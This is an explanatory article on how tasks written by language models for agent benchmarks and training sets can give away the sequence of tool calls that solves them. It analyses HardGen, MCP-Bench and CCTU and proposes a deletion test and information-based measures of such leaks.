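# How LLM-generated queries can leak the solution path in agent benchmarks

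## Synthetic queries and the solution path

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling software tools and reading the results before choosing its next step. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method, and train them on similar tasks. Language models now write many of these tasks. A common method is to start from a known sequence of tool calls and have a model write a request that the sequence would satisfy. The wording of the request may then reveal the steps of the solution. An agent that succeeds on such a task may only have followed those steps, so its success doesn't show whether it can plan, which is what the developers wanted to test.

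A query is the request given to the agent, and the query generator is the model that writes it. A tool is a function the agent can call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software, a tool definition has a unique name, a schema for the parameters and, optionally, a description of what the tool does. The agent reads these definitions and chooses tools on its own. It starts with both the query and the tool documentation, and the documentation alone often reveals part of the solution.

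An execution trace records what an agent does. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as a sequence of entries that each hold a tool, the arguments it received and the result it returned. A reference trace is one that developers use to build a task or check an agent. The solution path consists of the operations that solve the task and the dependencies between them. One solution path can have several traces, because calls that do not depend on each other can run in either order.

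### Why models write the tasks

Writing agent tasks by hand is slow. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that for each task, an author has to write the instructions, configure the environment, derive the correct sequence of calls and verify that an agent can reach the intended end state. The tasks also become outdated quickly, because the best agents soon score close to full marks and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Their generator, TASTE, samples sequences of tool names and has a language model build a task around each. It produced 278 tasks in three customer-service domains for $725, about $2.50 a task plus $10 per domain for choosing the sequences.

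Starting from tool sequences is attractive for coverage as well as price. Keren and colleagues argue that task writers who begin with a story and work out the tools afterwards cover a narrow and rather arbitrary set of tool combinations. By starting from the sequences, Keren and colleagues covered more than twice as many distinct combinations as τ²-Bench, the benchmark they were extending. Other recent generators also begin with the tools. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for tools whose outputs fit other tools' inputs and turns these dependency chains into tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a generator of training data that samples a chain of tools and composes user requests from it. In each case, the query generator has the solution's tools in its input when it writes the query.

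Synthetic queries are used in training data, which should teach a skill, and in benchmarks, which should measure it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines task validity as the condition that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark targets. Shortcuts violate this condition by letting agents pass without that capability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed the airline tasks of τ-bench 38% of the time, because some tasks were impossible by design and the grader counted inaction as success. A query that spells out the steps also creates a shortcut, at least when the benchmark targets planning, because an agent that cannot plan can still follow the steps.

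*From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training queries which list every intermediate step let a model rely on pattern matching, so it never learns to fill in unstated steps. Such queries may well teach a model to carry out instructions, which is a useful but different skill.

One set of queries can also serve both purposes. HardGen, Hao and colleagues' data generator, first produced a test query for each of 2,095 tools and ran two small open models on the queries. Both models failed on 1,204 of the tools, and HardGen then used those tools to guide the generation of training data. A test query that gave away its steps could have made a difficult tool look easy and kept it out of the training set.

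### Three queries for one trace

Hao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a purchase of plane tickets. The agent has a tool called get_zipcode, which takes a city name and returns a zip code, and a tool called buy_tickets, which takes two zip codes and returns a ticket number. The reference trace has three calls: get_zipcode for Rivermist, get_zipcode for Stonebrook, then buy_tickets with the two codes. (Real airlines do not sell by zip code. The oddity is useful here, since general knowledge about booking flights will not supply the missing step.)

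The paper gives two queries for this trace, one "easy" and one "hard". The table adds a third, written for comparison, that reveals more of the solution path than either by naming the tools.

| Query | Source | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Call get_zipcode for Rivermist and for Stonebrook, then pass both codes to buy_tickets. | Constructed | Nothing about the path |
| Look up the zip codes of Rivermist and Stonebrook, then use them to buy air tickets from one to the other. | Hao and colleagues, "easy" query, paraphrased | Which tool performs each operation |
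| "Please purchase air tickets between the city Rivermist and the city Stonebrook." | Hao and colleagues, "hard" query | That the purchase needs zip codes, where to get them, and which tools to use |

The last of these is a goal-level query, which states the desired outcome and its constraints but not the steps. To solve it, the agent has to detect that the request gives city names while the purchase tool accepts only codes. In Hao and colleagues' worked solution, the model detects this mismatch, plans two lookups and a purchase, and issues both lookups together. A hint gave it some help, though it did little more than restate the goal.

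The middle query reveals the whole order of the steps, even though it contains no tool names and a search for the strings "get_zipcode" and "buy_tickets" would not flag it.

### The deletion test

A phrase in a query is a leak if deleting it makes the solution path harder to find without changing which outcomes are accepted.

Without the instruction to look up the zip codes and the later mention of using them, the middle query still asks for tickets between Rivermist and Stonebrook, and exactly the same tickets satisfy it. The agent now has to discover the lookup for itself, so the deleted words were a leak. Both mentions have to be removed together. If only the first is removed, the remaining reference to zip codes is enough of a hint, so a test that removed one phrase at a time could miss both leaks.

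The city name "Stonebrook" helps the agent along the path, since it is the argument of one of the calls. But deleting it would leave the task underspecified, because the query would no longer determine which ticket is correct. Parameter values like this therefore pass the test and stay in the query. Constraints pass for the same reason. If the user wanted the cheapest fare and the agent also had a tool for comparing fares, the word "cheapest" would point to that tool, but deleting it would let an expensive ticket count as correct.

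Real queries are harder to judge. In one of the tasks that Wang and colleagues print, the user asks about a mutation found in melanoma, including what ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, has on its harmfulness. Naming the database narrows the choice of tools considerably. The name has to stay if the user needs ClinVar's assessment in particular, because it is then part of the outcome, but it is a leak if the grader would accept the same fact from any reliable source. The same query also contains the remark "I'm a bit stuck piecing everything together", which is harmless filler because removing it would change neither the outcome nor the difficulty.

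So the test depends on what the grader accepts, and graders differ. Benchmarks in the τ-Bench family mostly compare the final state of the database with a target state, and Keren and colleagues note that many different sequences of calls can be correct if they reach it. Hao and colleagues use a stricter rule in training, rewarding only calls that exactly match the reference. Under a rule like that, query wording that fixes an arbitrary order of calls could decide whether an agent gets credit, even though the user ends up with the same ticket. It seems better to define the outcome by what the user asked to have at the end, and to treat any dependence on the extra words as a flaw in the grader.

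A leak in this sense is in the wording of the task, so even an agent that has never seen the benchmark can benefit from it. This differs from contamination, in which test answers reach a model through its training data or through web search during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that web search exposed answers for about 3% of questions.

### How much a query reveals

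The deletion test returns a yes or a no, but leaks come in sizes. The query with the tool names reveals more than the one that only describes the lookup. A natural measure is the information that a query carries about the reference trace beyond what the goal and the tool documentation already give. Write Y for the sequence of tools in the trace, B for the baseline (the goal and the documentation together) and Q for the full query. The measure is then

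H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, Q)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y, in bits. The baseline has to include every constraint and parameter value that the deletion test protects. Otherwise a query would score as leaky merely for being complete.

Suppose an agent has 10 tools and a task takes three calls in a fixed order, with repeats allowed. There are 1,000 possible sequences, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of information. If the query reveals two of the calls and their positions, only 10 sequences remain, and identifying the right one takes another 3.32 bits. The query has therefore revealed log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, two thirds of the total.

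This assumes that all 1,000 sequences were equally likely before the agent read the revealing words, which will almost never be true. When Keren and colleagues drew tools uniformly at random, a language model judged only 6.7% of the resulting sequences plausible. If that share held here, the agent would start with 67 plausible sequences. Identifying one of them would take 6.07 bits, less than the 6.64 bits that the two calls appeared to reveal. A specific goal would rule out more sequences, and so would documentation like that of buy_tickets, whose parameters make it nearly obvious that the agent must get zip codes from somewhere.

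Taken to its extreme, this reasoning makes the measure useless. An observer with unlimited computing power could often derive the entire path from the goal and the documentation. Its uncertainty would then be zero from the start, so even a query that lists the tools by name would give it no new information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this difficulty in general terms. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In classical information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but anyone without the key learns almost nothing. They therefore count only the information that a restricted family of predictors, called V, can extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, added the baseline.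 They train one predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the material under study, then subtract the first one's performance from the second's. They studied what the layers of a neural network encode about grammar, but the same subtraction can be applied to queries fairly easily.

The nearest precedent with ordinary text is *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), which scores the explanations that models give for their answers. In one example, the question is where mushrooms keep fresh, and the answer is the refrigerator. An explanation that merely joins the question and answer into a sentence makes the answer perfectly predictable but explains nothing. Older metrics gave such sentences high scores because they measured only whether the explanation helped a model predict the answer. *REV* uses the joined sentence as a baseline and credits an explanation only for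 what it adds. For agent tasks, the goal-level query would be the baseline and would score zero by construction.

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) gives a simple formula for the value of a single prompt to a single model that answers without thinking first. The value for a given target is the base-two logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability with the prompt to its probability without it, so a prompt worth b bits makes the target 2ᵇ times as likely. In an invented example, a strong agent finds the ticket sequence with probability 0.80 from the goal-level query and 0.99 when the query describes the lookup, so the description is worth 0.31 bits. For a weak agent that goes from 0.10 to 0.90, the same description is worth 3.17 bits. How much a query leaks therefore depends on the agent, and the value can be negative if the wording misleads it.

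Most current agents think before they act, and Pass's full measure accounts for this by counting thinking as well. Under this version, b bits means that reproducing the target typically takes 2ᵇ times as many tokens without the prompt as with it. A query can therefore leak the solution path without changing the success rate, if the agent would have found the lookup anyway and the query only removed the need to search for it.

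Pass also warns that the result depends on what one declares the target to be. If the target is a mathematical proof with a random string attached, a prompt that supplies the string gets a high value even though it contributes nothing to the mathematics. The same problem can arise with traces. In the ticket example, the two lookups can happen in either order. If the target is the literal trace, including arguments, and both orders are equally likely, a query that puts Rivermist first gets one bit for revealing a choice that makes no difference. Pass's remedy is to score a canonical form of the target, where one is available. For the tickets, that would be the solution path itself, with both lookups in either order and then the purchase.

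## How a pipeline writes and filters queries

Several models usually handle a task before an agent sees it. Each receives part of the solution, along with instructions about what to leave out. Hao et al. and Wang et al. both print their prompts, so readers can trace how solution steps might get from the tool calls into the query's final wording.

### HardGen: writing from a summary

HardGen starts from 1,204 tools that models get wrong. Hao and colleagues arranged these tools in a graph, where an arrow from one tool to another means that the first has to run before the second. The graph also records which values each parameter accepts and which outputs fit which inputs. A sampler then picks a target tool. It may call a tool only when all of that tool's prerequisites have run. Until the target is available, the sampler calls the available tool closest to it in the graph. HardGen executes every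 call as it goes, so the finished trace is known to run. The resulting dataset has 27,000 trajectories of one to eight calls each, with an average of 3.21.

Four models then turn the trace into a training example. They are really one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with four different prompts.

| Role | What it sees | What it has to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | The whole trace, with tools, arguments and results | Intermediate values among the parameters, individual steps in the description |
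| Query generator | The name, parameters and description of an "advanced tool" | The intermediate steps, the names of the original tools |
| Solver | The query, the original tools' documentation, the advanced tool's description | Nothing |
| Verifier | The query, the solver's attempt, the correct call, the execution result | The answer itself |

The advanced tool is a summary of the trace, written as if a single tool did the whole job. In the plane ticket example, it takes two city names and returns a ticket. The query generator writes a request that this tool would satisfy. Because the tool does not exist, the agent has to get the same result with the real tools and work out the steps left out of the summary.

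This is a sensible way to keep steps out of a query, since a generator that was not given the zip code lookup is unlikely to mention it. But the summary can still reveal the steps. The tool maker has the full trace, and it is instructed to make the advanced tool cover every step while explaining only the goal in the description. Suppose it had written "Looks up the zip codes of two cities and buys a ticket between them" (an invented description). Without the trace to compare this with, the generator could easily treat the lookup as part of what the user wants. The generator must also avoid naming the original tools, but it has no list of their names. HardGen does not compare the description with the trace before giving it to the generator.

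The generator still needs some details, such as the two city names in the ticket query. Its prompt has slots for the advanced tool's name, parameters and description but none for values, so the city names presumably arrive with the parameters. The tool maker therefore has to separate the values in the trace that a user would know (the cities) from those the agent should find out (the zip codes). Hao and colleagues tell it to exclude intermediate values. A zip code in the query would be a serious leak, because it is the result of a call that the agent was supposed to make.

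The prompt also gives the generator a worked example that contrasts the easy ticket query with the hard one. Below the hard query, it lists the steps the agent should infer, including the two calls to get_zipcode. This chain is irrelevant to any other task, so it can't leak directly. Still, showing a model a tool chain is a slightly odd way to teach it to keep tool chains out of its writing.

The method can produce queries that leave out steps the agent must take. In one trajectory that Hao and colleagues print, the user asks for the contents of a file in one directory and then for the last seven lines of a file in a subdirectory. The tools that display files work only in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory twice, and the query mentions neither change. However, the two requests come in the same order as the calls in the trace. A user might well ask in that order anyway,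 but it means the agent doesn't have to decide which file to display first.

### The solver-verifier loop

The solver must reproduce the trace. As a hint, it gets the advanced tool's description and a note that it must achieve the same result with the original tools. If its call differs from the one in the trace, the verifier explains what went wrong without giving the answer. In the prompt's example, the solver has tried to buy tickets without zip codes. The verifier points out that the tool requires zip codes and suggests considering what information to obtain first, which comes close to giving the answer. The solver gets up to three attempts at each step. HardGen keeps a trace only if the solver eventually matches every call in it.

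So the loop shows that a solver can get from the query to the trace with a hint and some coaching. The query may still be insufficient by itself, because the hint may contain something that the query lacks. Without the hint, the solver rarely succeeded. The loop also doesn't reject a query for giving too much away. If the query lists the steps and the solver therefore gets every call right at the first attempt, the trace passes.

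### MCP-Bench: removing the steps afterwards

MCP-Bench does the opposite, first generating a task description full of steps and then trying to remove them. The benchmark draws on 28 servers, programs that each offer a set of tools under the Model Context Protocol, with 250 tools in total. For each task, Wang and colleagues gave an OpenAI model, o4-mini, the descriptions of the tools on one, two or three servers. In a single response, the model had to analyze how the tools depend on each other and write a detailed task that uses those dependencies. The prompt requires maximum complexity, with several tools used in a specific sequence and decision points where one result determines what to do next. It also requires concrete values throughout, so the agent never has to request more information. The researchers didn't ask the model to hide anything, which is reasonable at this stage because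 the detailed task serves as a specification.

The pipeline then filters tasks for quality. A model rates each task out of 10 for solvability and for practical usefulness, and Wang and colleagues discard any task that scores below 9 for solvability or below 5 for usefulness. The solvability rubric gives 8 or 9 to tasks that are clearly solvable with minor ambiguities, and only 6 or 7 to tasks where "some steps may be challenging or unclear". If the model follows this rubric, the filter will reject tasks with challenging steps, which seems strange for a benchmark meant to be hard. The filter probably also favors descriptions that spell out their steps, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

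Tasks that pass go on to fuzzing, the rewrite into a conversational request. The fuzzing model sees the whole detailed task. Of the tools, it sees only how many there are. The prompt has a long list of prohibitions:

- tool names and technical implementation details
- the names of servers and platforms, such as PubMed or Google Maps
- lists, enumerations and step-by-step instructions
- formal task language, such as "perform" or "execute", and openings like "I need to analyze"

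The model should write the way a person asks for help, with some context, some hesitation and perhaps a mention of a demanding boss, but it has to keep the data the task needs. In one of the prompt's examples, an instruction to calculate the thermal efficiency of a heat exchanger becomes a complaint that the exchanger "doesn't seem very efficient to me". The rewritten query keeps the two temperatures and the flow rate.

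Much of this list concerns style, so a request can be chatty, hesitant and full of contractions and still describe the solution steps in order. The ban on tool names is also hard to obey without knowing the names, especially when they are ordinary words. The benchmark's mathematics tools include "determinant", "rank", "gradient" and "sum", and a student asking about a linear algebra problem could hardly avoid all of them.

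One released query, printed in the 2026 conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper, shows how much of the solution path can remain after filtering. In it, a student asks for help with a three-asset portfolio and, after a conversational opening, lists the steps of the calculation. The agent should check the determinant of the covariance matrix and, if it is close to zero, keep scaling the matrix up by 0.1% until it isn't. Next it should compute the eigenvalues and the condition number, which measures how sensitive the results are to small errors. If the condition number is above 100, the agent should build a pseudoinverse through singular value decomposition; otherwise it should use the ordinary inverse. It should then multiply the result by the expected returns to get the portfolio weights, and check that they sum to 1 by taking a dot product with [1,1,1]. The benchmark has a tool for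 each of these operations.

The student asks for the determinant and the condition number, so they are part of the outcome rather than leaks. The dot product is a leak because it is a roundabout way of adding three numbers, and any other way would give the same sum. The conditional steps are stranger, because the agent will never need the pseudoinverse when the query's numbers give a determinant of about 0.00054 and a condition number of about 4.4. Scaling the matrix would not fix a zero determinant either, since zero times anything is still zero. It looks as if the first model added decision points because the prompt required them, and the fuzzing model then kept them in friendlier language.

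### Which checks come after the rewrite

The pipeline doesn't automatically check the final wording for leaks, whether it filters queries before or after fuzzing them. The paper is inconsistent about the order. In both versions, Wang and colleagues describe filtering first, but the prompt for the quality filter in the 2025 version has a slot for the fuzzy description, with a note that this is what the agent sees. The filter either ran first and never scored the text that agents receive, or used the slot and scored that text only for solvability and usefulness.

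Wang and colleagues also had people inspect the tasks to check that they were realistic and executable and that the dependency analysis was reasonable. They don't say whether this happened before or after fuzzing. An attentive inspector might notice a query that spells out the solution steps, but the stated criteria did not include leaks.

At the grading stage, a judge model sees both versions and is instructed to score task completion and tool choice against the detailed one, which the agent never saw. The prompt also allows for an agent reading the fuzzy version differently and still being right. But an agent can lose points for missing a requirement that fuzzing removed, so queries that stay close to the detailed text should produce higher scores. This gives query writers an incentive to write such queries, which will preserve some solution steps along with legitimate requirements.

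### CCTU: a ban on hints

In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether agents can use tools while obeying explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of calls. They took 200 existing questions with their tools, had a model find a correct solution to each, and then had it add constraints compatible with that solution. They gave the model the solution when it wrote the constraints, but their prompt instructed it not to treat that solution as the only one and to remove anything that dictates which tools or parameter values to use.

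A separate prompt produces a few sentences of background for each task. It gives the model the task and the tools, and instructs it to avoid "any hints, examples, or methodological guidance for solving the task". This is the most direct such prohibition in the three pipelines, and probably the easiest to follow, because the background only has to explain why the task matters, which rarely requires mentioning the steps.

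The last prompt in the pipeline, however, inserts the constraints into the agent's instructions word for word, including any tool names. A constraint can require the agent to call one tool before another, which reveals part of the solution path. By the deletion test this is not a leak, since the benchmark rejects calls in the wrong order and removing the constraint would change what counts as success. Limits on tool calls can also reveal part of the solution without being leaks by this test. One question asks for the combined wattage of two kitchen appliances and allows the agent at most two tool calls. The agent needs exactly two, so the limit also reveals the length of the solution.

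Ye and colleagues also filtered the tasks, but only for contradictions between constraints, between a constraint and the structure of the question, and between a constraint and the tools. Human reviewers then revised about a fifth of the tasks, and the wording problems they found were mainly contradictions of the same three types. None of the three pipelines has a check after the writing stage that is explicitly meant to find leaks.

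### When training queries serve as a test

HardGen's list of failed tools comes from an earlier round of query writing. Hao and colleagues labeled a tool as challenging if two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both got the wrong result on its one hard query. They labeled 57% of the tools as challenging.

Each tool's label is based on how two models did on one query. A model can fail because the tool is difficult to use, but also because it got a prerequisite wrong earlier in the trace or because the query was unclear. A leak that helps only one of the two models is enough to keep a tool off the list. Hao and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened. A second, independently written query for each tool would have given some idea of how stable the labels are.

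They did test whether hard queries make better training data. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct outputs, once with the hard queries and once without them. They then compared the two versions on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established benchmark for tool use. The results differed most clearly on its multi-turn tasks, where the user makes several requests in a row.

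| Model | Test | Without hard queries | With hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn | 54.38 | 63.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | Single-turn | 84.17 | 87.14 |
| Llama-3-3B | Multi-turn | 32.23 | 40.13 |
| Llama-3-3B | Single-turn | 79.08 | 84.05 |

Hard queries helped in all four comparisons, but they weren't the main source of improvement. On the multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 22.13 before any of this training and gained 41 points in total, 32 of which came from training on data without hard queries.

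The experiment provides little evidence about leaks, because Hao and colleagues did not measure how much either set of queries revealed. They also don't describe what the training data contained in place of the hard queries. The two sets may have differed in length, vocabulary or number of examples as well as in how openly they stated the steps. The result fits the view that models learn more when they have to find the steps themselves, but it would look much the same if the hard queries were more varied. It also can't show that the hard queries were free of leaks, since a set in which a third of the queries leaked might still be better training data than one in which all of them did.

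### How a solvability filter selects for leaks

Developers have good reason to discard tasks that no solver can complete, because many are broken. But a query that reveals its steps is easier to solve, so it is more likely to pass this filter. In a made-up example, suppose a generator writes 1,000 queries, of which 30% leak, and a solver completes 90% of the leaking queries and 50% of the others.

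| | Written | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Not leaking | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Share that leaks | 30% | 44% | 8% |

If the developers keep only the queries the solver completed, the share of queries that leak rises from 30% to 44%, even though no query has changed. In general, the filter multiplies the odds that a query leaks by the survival rate of leaking queries divided by that of the other queries, here 90/50 = 1.8. A second, independent filter with the same rates would raise the share to 58%.

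How much a filter raises the share of leaking queries depends on the ratio of their pass rate to that of the other queries, so a filter that nearly every query passes has little effect. If the solver had three independent attempts at each query, with the same chances each time, it would complete 99.9% of the leaking queries and 87.5% of the others. The share of leaks would then rise only to 33%. HardGen's solver gets retries, hints and feedback, which probably weaken the effect in the same way. In a trial where candidate models each generated 2,000 trajectories, the model that Hao and colleagues chose reached a correctness rate of 89% with three attempts. If this means that 89% of queries passed the filter, a starting share of 30% could not have risen above 34%, even if every leaking query passed.

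HardGen's matching rule partly counteracts this because it favors queries that happen to fix the order of interchangeable calls. MCP-Bench filters tasks by a model's rating instead of running a solver, but the same calculation applies if explicit tasks get higher ratings. Fuzzing then removes some of the steps that the filter favored. Nobody has measured how often leaking and non-leaking queries survive either pipeline, so the size of the effect is unknown.

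### Keeping only the failures

Developers who want a hard benchmark may instead keep only the tasks that a solver fails. In the example, this reduces leaking queries to 8% of the set. But a solver can also fail because a query is broken or too unclear for any agent to complete. Suppose 50 of the 700 queries that don't leak have these faults. They make up 5% of what the generator wrote but 13% of the 380 failures, because the solver fails all 50.

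This gets worse as solvers improve. A stronger solver that failed only 5% of the 950 sound queries would leave about 48 of them in the set, along with the same 50 broken ones. More than half of this supposedly hard benchmark would then be impossible. Agents would score badly on it, and it would be difficult to tell from the scores alone whether they could not plan or the queries had no solution.

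HardGen uses both kinds of filter, but on different queries. It selects tools using queries that two small models failed, then writes new queries for training and keeps only the traces that a solver with hints can reproduce. A stricter pipeline would put the same queries through both filters, keeping those that a solver fails without help but solves with a hint. In principle, the second filter should then remove much of the broken material that the first tends to select. Some unclear queries would still get through, because the hint can supply the missing information.

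## How wording gives away the steps

The queries printed in Hao et al. and Wang et al. mostly avoid tool names, but much of their wording still points to particular tools. Both papers also describe the tools, so readers can compare the queries with the descriptions phrase by phrase.

### Six kinds of leaking wording

The examples in this table come from the printed queries. The rewrites are new.

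| Kind of wording | Example | Goal-level rewrite | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb that paraphrases a tool description | "Determine the current working directory path" | Which folder am I in? | None |
| Order words | "Once I have a few candidates, I need to know their dates" | Find me some New Kingdom chairs and give their dates. | None |
| Intermediate result | "figure out the largest and smallest eigenvalue, and compute the condition number" | What is the condition number? | None, since the user's final list leaves out the eigenvalues |
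| Deliverables that match tools one to one | An article summary, five key facts, a short version of one section, some related topics | Give me a page of background on New Kingdom furniture. | The user gets something different |
| Named data source | "what Wikipedia says about Ancient Egyptian furniture" | What do we know about ancient Egyptian furniture? | None, unless the user needs Wikipedia in particular |
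| Value in the form a tool expects | "about 500 tokens' worth" of documentation | About 500 words of documentation | Almost none |

Close paraphrases of the tool description are the easiest to detect, because overlap scores can pick up the shared words.

A query can reveal the order of the steps without words like "first" and "then". In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a student needs an example of ancient Egyptian seating from the Metropolitan Museum in New York. The museum's server has three tools. One lists the departments, one searches the collection and returns object IDs, and one fetches an object's details by its ID. The student admits to not knowing what the museum calls its Egyptian department or how to find chairs with pictures, then asks for the dates and materials of the candidates. These match the three tools in the order they would naturally be used. The doubts are leaks,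 because what the student finally asks for includes neither the department's name nor a way of searching. They may well come from the fuzzing prompt's instruction to include hesitation, which the model seems to have followed by making the student unsure about two steps of the task.

A query that mentions an intermediate result reveals the call that produces it, as the zip codes did in the ticket example. In the portfolio task, a student who mentions the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix also reveals how to calculate its condition number, which is the largest divided by the smallest. Neither of the task's two servers has a tool that returns a condition number, so the agent would otherwise have to come up with this method itself.

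Queries sometimes ask for intermediate results among the deliverables. The museum student asks for object IDs, which one tool returns and the next takes as input. A professor is unlikely to care about them, but they make the answer easy to check, so a benchmark developer might want to keep them.

The same student wants four things from Wikipedia: a summary of an article, its key facts, a short version of one section and a few related topics. The Wikipedia server has a separate tool for each. Naming Wikipedia also narrows the choice of tools, as naming ClinVar did in the melanoma query. This can save an agent real work in MCP-Bench, which adds ten irrelevant servers, with more than 100 tools in total, to every task.

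The request for 500 tokens comes from a programmer who needs a passage on Flask, a web framework, for a team's project guide. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and few programmers measure documentation in them. The user wants a short excerpt, so the number passes the deletion test, but the unit looks like it came from a tool setting. Elsewhere in the query, the user asks for about 500 words, which would have been enough.

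### The hiking query

Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks is to plan a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. It uses three servers, for maps, national parks and weather.

| Wording in the query | Matching tool | What the tool's description covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parks in Colorado, Utah or Wyoming with trails and campgrounds | findParks | Parks by state, name or activity |
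| The three closest "by drive time" | maps_distance_matrix | Travel distances and durations between several places |
| "any active alerts" | getAlerts | Current closures, hazards and other alerts |
| "more than a 50% chance of rain" | get_weather_forecast_tool | Forecasts for 1 to 10 days |
| Visitor center hours | getVisitorCenters | Visitor centers and their operating hours |
| Where to "secure a campsite" | getCampgrounds | Availability and reservations |
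| Where to "catch an event" | getEvents | Upcoming events at parks |
| Hotels within 20 km | search_nearby | Nearby places, filtered by keyword or distance |
| Elevation change | maps_elevation | Height above sea level at a location |
| Turn-by-turn directions | maps_directions | Turn-by-turn directions between two locations |

Ten phrases in the query match ten tools, some almost word for word. Wang and colleagues list 15 of the 17 tools on the three servers as useful for this task. An agent could identify most of those 15 by going through the query phrase by phrase.

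No phrase in the query clearly points to any of the other five tools, and some of the real planning involves them. Two of them convert place names into coordinates and back. The current weather tool takes a city, not a national park. If the forecast tool works the same way, the agent has to find a town near each park before it can check for rain. The query mentions nearby towns only in connection with hotels.

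The agent also has to work out how to measure elevation change. The elevation tool returns the height of a location, so the agent has to look up at least two heights and subtract one from the other. Even that could mislead on a road through the Rocky Mountains, because two valleys at the same height would give a change of zero, however high the pass between them. The agent also can't request directions until it has chosen the parks and put them in order, and that choice depends on the drive times and campgrounds.

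The deletion test removes surprisingly little from the query. Without the request for turn-by-turn directions, an answer that omitted them would be acceptable, so the request is part of the outcome. The same is true of the alerts, the visitor center hours and the hotels. The clearest leak is the suggestion to look at a few of the best parks and then narrow them down by drive time, though few agents would need that hint. The user could have asked for the three closest parks with good trails and campgrounds, and the same parks would have qualified.

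### Two requests about files

The file trajectory that Hao and colleagues print has two requests and six tool calls. In the first request, the user asks for the current directory and everything in it. The second is the one about displaying two files.

| Call | Wording that points to it |
|---|---|
| pwd | "Determine the current working directory path" |
| find | "search for all files and directories", including subdirectories |
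| cd to data | None for the action, though "in the data directory" supplies the folder |
| cat | "Display the contents" |
| cd to raw | None for the action, though "in the raw subdirectory" supplies the folder |
| tail | "display the last 7 lines" |

Both calls in the first request are easy to guess. The name pwd stands for "print working directory", which is nearly what the user asks for. The mention of subdirectories rules out ls, the obvious alternative to find, and the model rejects ls for that reason in its printed reasoning. The user also says "and then" between the two parts, which suggests an order that the task doesn't need, since the search doesn't use the directory's path. The model issues both calls together.

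A query that states only the goal might be "Where am I, and what files are in here, including subfolders?" It has the same correct answers, and a capable agent would probably choose the same tools, so the original wording may have helped it very little.

The second request hides more, because the agent has to infer both directory changes from the limits of cat and tail. The two folder names give it some help. It already has a list of the files and their locations from the first request, so it may not need the names, even though they look like required parameter values. If no other files have the same names, the user could leave the folders out and the same text would still be correct, so the folder names are leaks by the deletion test.

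The order of the files also helps the agent. The raw folder is inside the data folder. If the agent can move only one folder at a time, starting with the file in raw would take three directory changes instead of two, because it would have to go back up. A goal-level version would ask for the contents of unggv.json and the last seven lines of dtpsp.json, in either order. But under Hao and colleagues' exact-match reward, the query has to keep the original order.

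The query describes the action for four of the six calls. The other two are the ones that need planning, so the leak is only partial, and simply counting matching phrases would overstate it.

### When users want the details

People do ask for specific things, which is a serious objection to reading queries this way. Hikers want directions and opening hours, and leaving these out of the query would change the task. If every phrase is a legitimate request, nothing needs to be removed, and the agent has received clear instructions.

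Many phrases that hint at a tool should stay in the query because they help determine the correct answer. In a medical task from Wang and colleagues, a doctor wants a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and suggests a method called PREVENT. This nearly gives away the name of a tool, prevent_cvd_risk. But the same server has another tool that estimates ten-year heart risk by the Framingham score. The two can return different percentages, so naming PREVENT helps settle which one is correct.

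However, the deletion test doesn't check whether a user would want everything the query asks for. If the goal-level ticket query also said "and tell me both zip codes", the zip codes would count as part of the outcome, so the test would keep them even though they reveal the lookup as plainly as before. A query generator can turn almost any step into a deliverable this way.

The medical query describes what looks like a real case. A doctor wants to recommend a heart-healthy, low-glycemic diet and asks for the nutrition facts of one medium apple and one medium banana. One of the task's three servers is FruityVice, whose only tool looks up nutrition facts for fruit, and the task generator had instructions to use every server. It's hard to believe the doctor would have asked about the apple and the banana otherwise.

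Asking whether this user would want the item if no tool supplied it can also catch such cases, though the answer is a matter of judgment.

| Wording | Does deleting it change the accepted outcome? | Would the user want it anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the museum department's name | No | No | Leak |
| "then narrow it down" in the hiking query | No | No | Leak, though a small one |
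| Turn-by-turn directions | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| PREVENT | Yes | Probably | Legitimate |
| Nutrition facts for an apple and a banana | Yes | Doubtful | Probably a step presented as a deliverable |
| Zip codes added to the ticket query (constructed) | Yes | No | Step presented as a deliverable |

A query can leave an agent little to plan even when its requests are realistic. A hiker might want nearly everything in the hiking query, but together the requests cover most of the tools on three servers. Rewording the query won't fix this, because the task consists of those requests. Such a task can test whether an agent carries out a long list of requests accurately, but a high score would be weak evidence of planning.

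To test planning, the developers would have to change what the user wants. One way is to replace a list of checks with the condition they are meant to verify. Another of Wang and colleagues' queries, about camping in Yosemite, does this only in part. The user wants campgrounds that are open on the dates of the trip, which is a condition, and that have no current alerts or closures, which reveals that the agent should use the alerts tool. If the user instead said "Everything has to be open when I get there", the agent would have to work out for itself that it should check alerts and opening hours.

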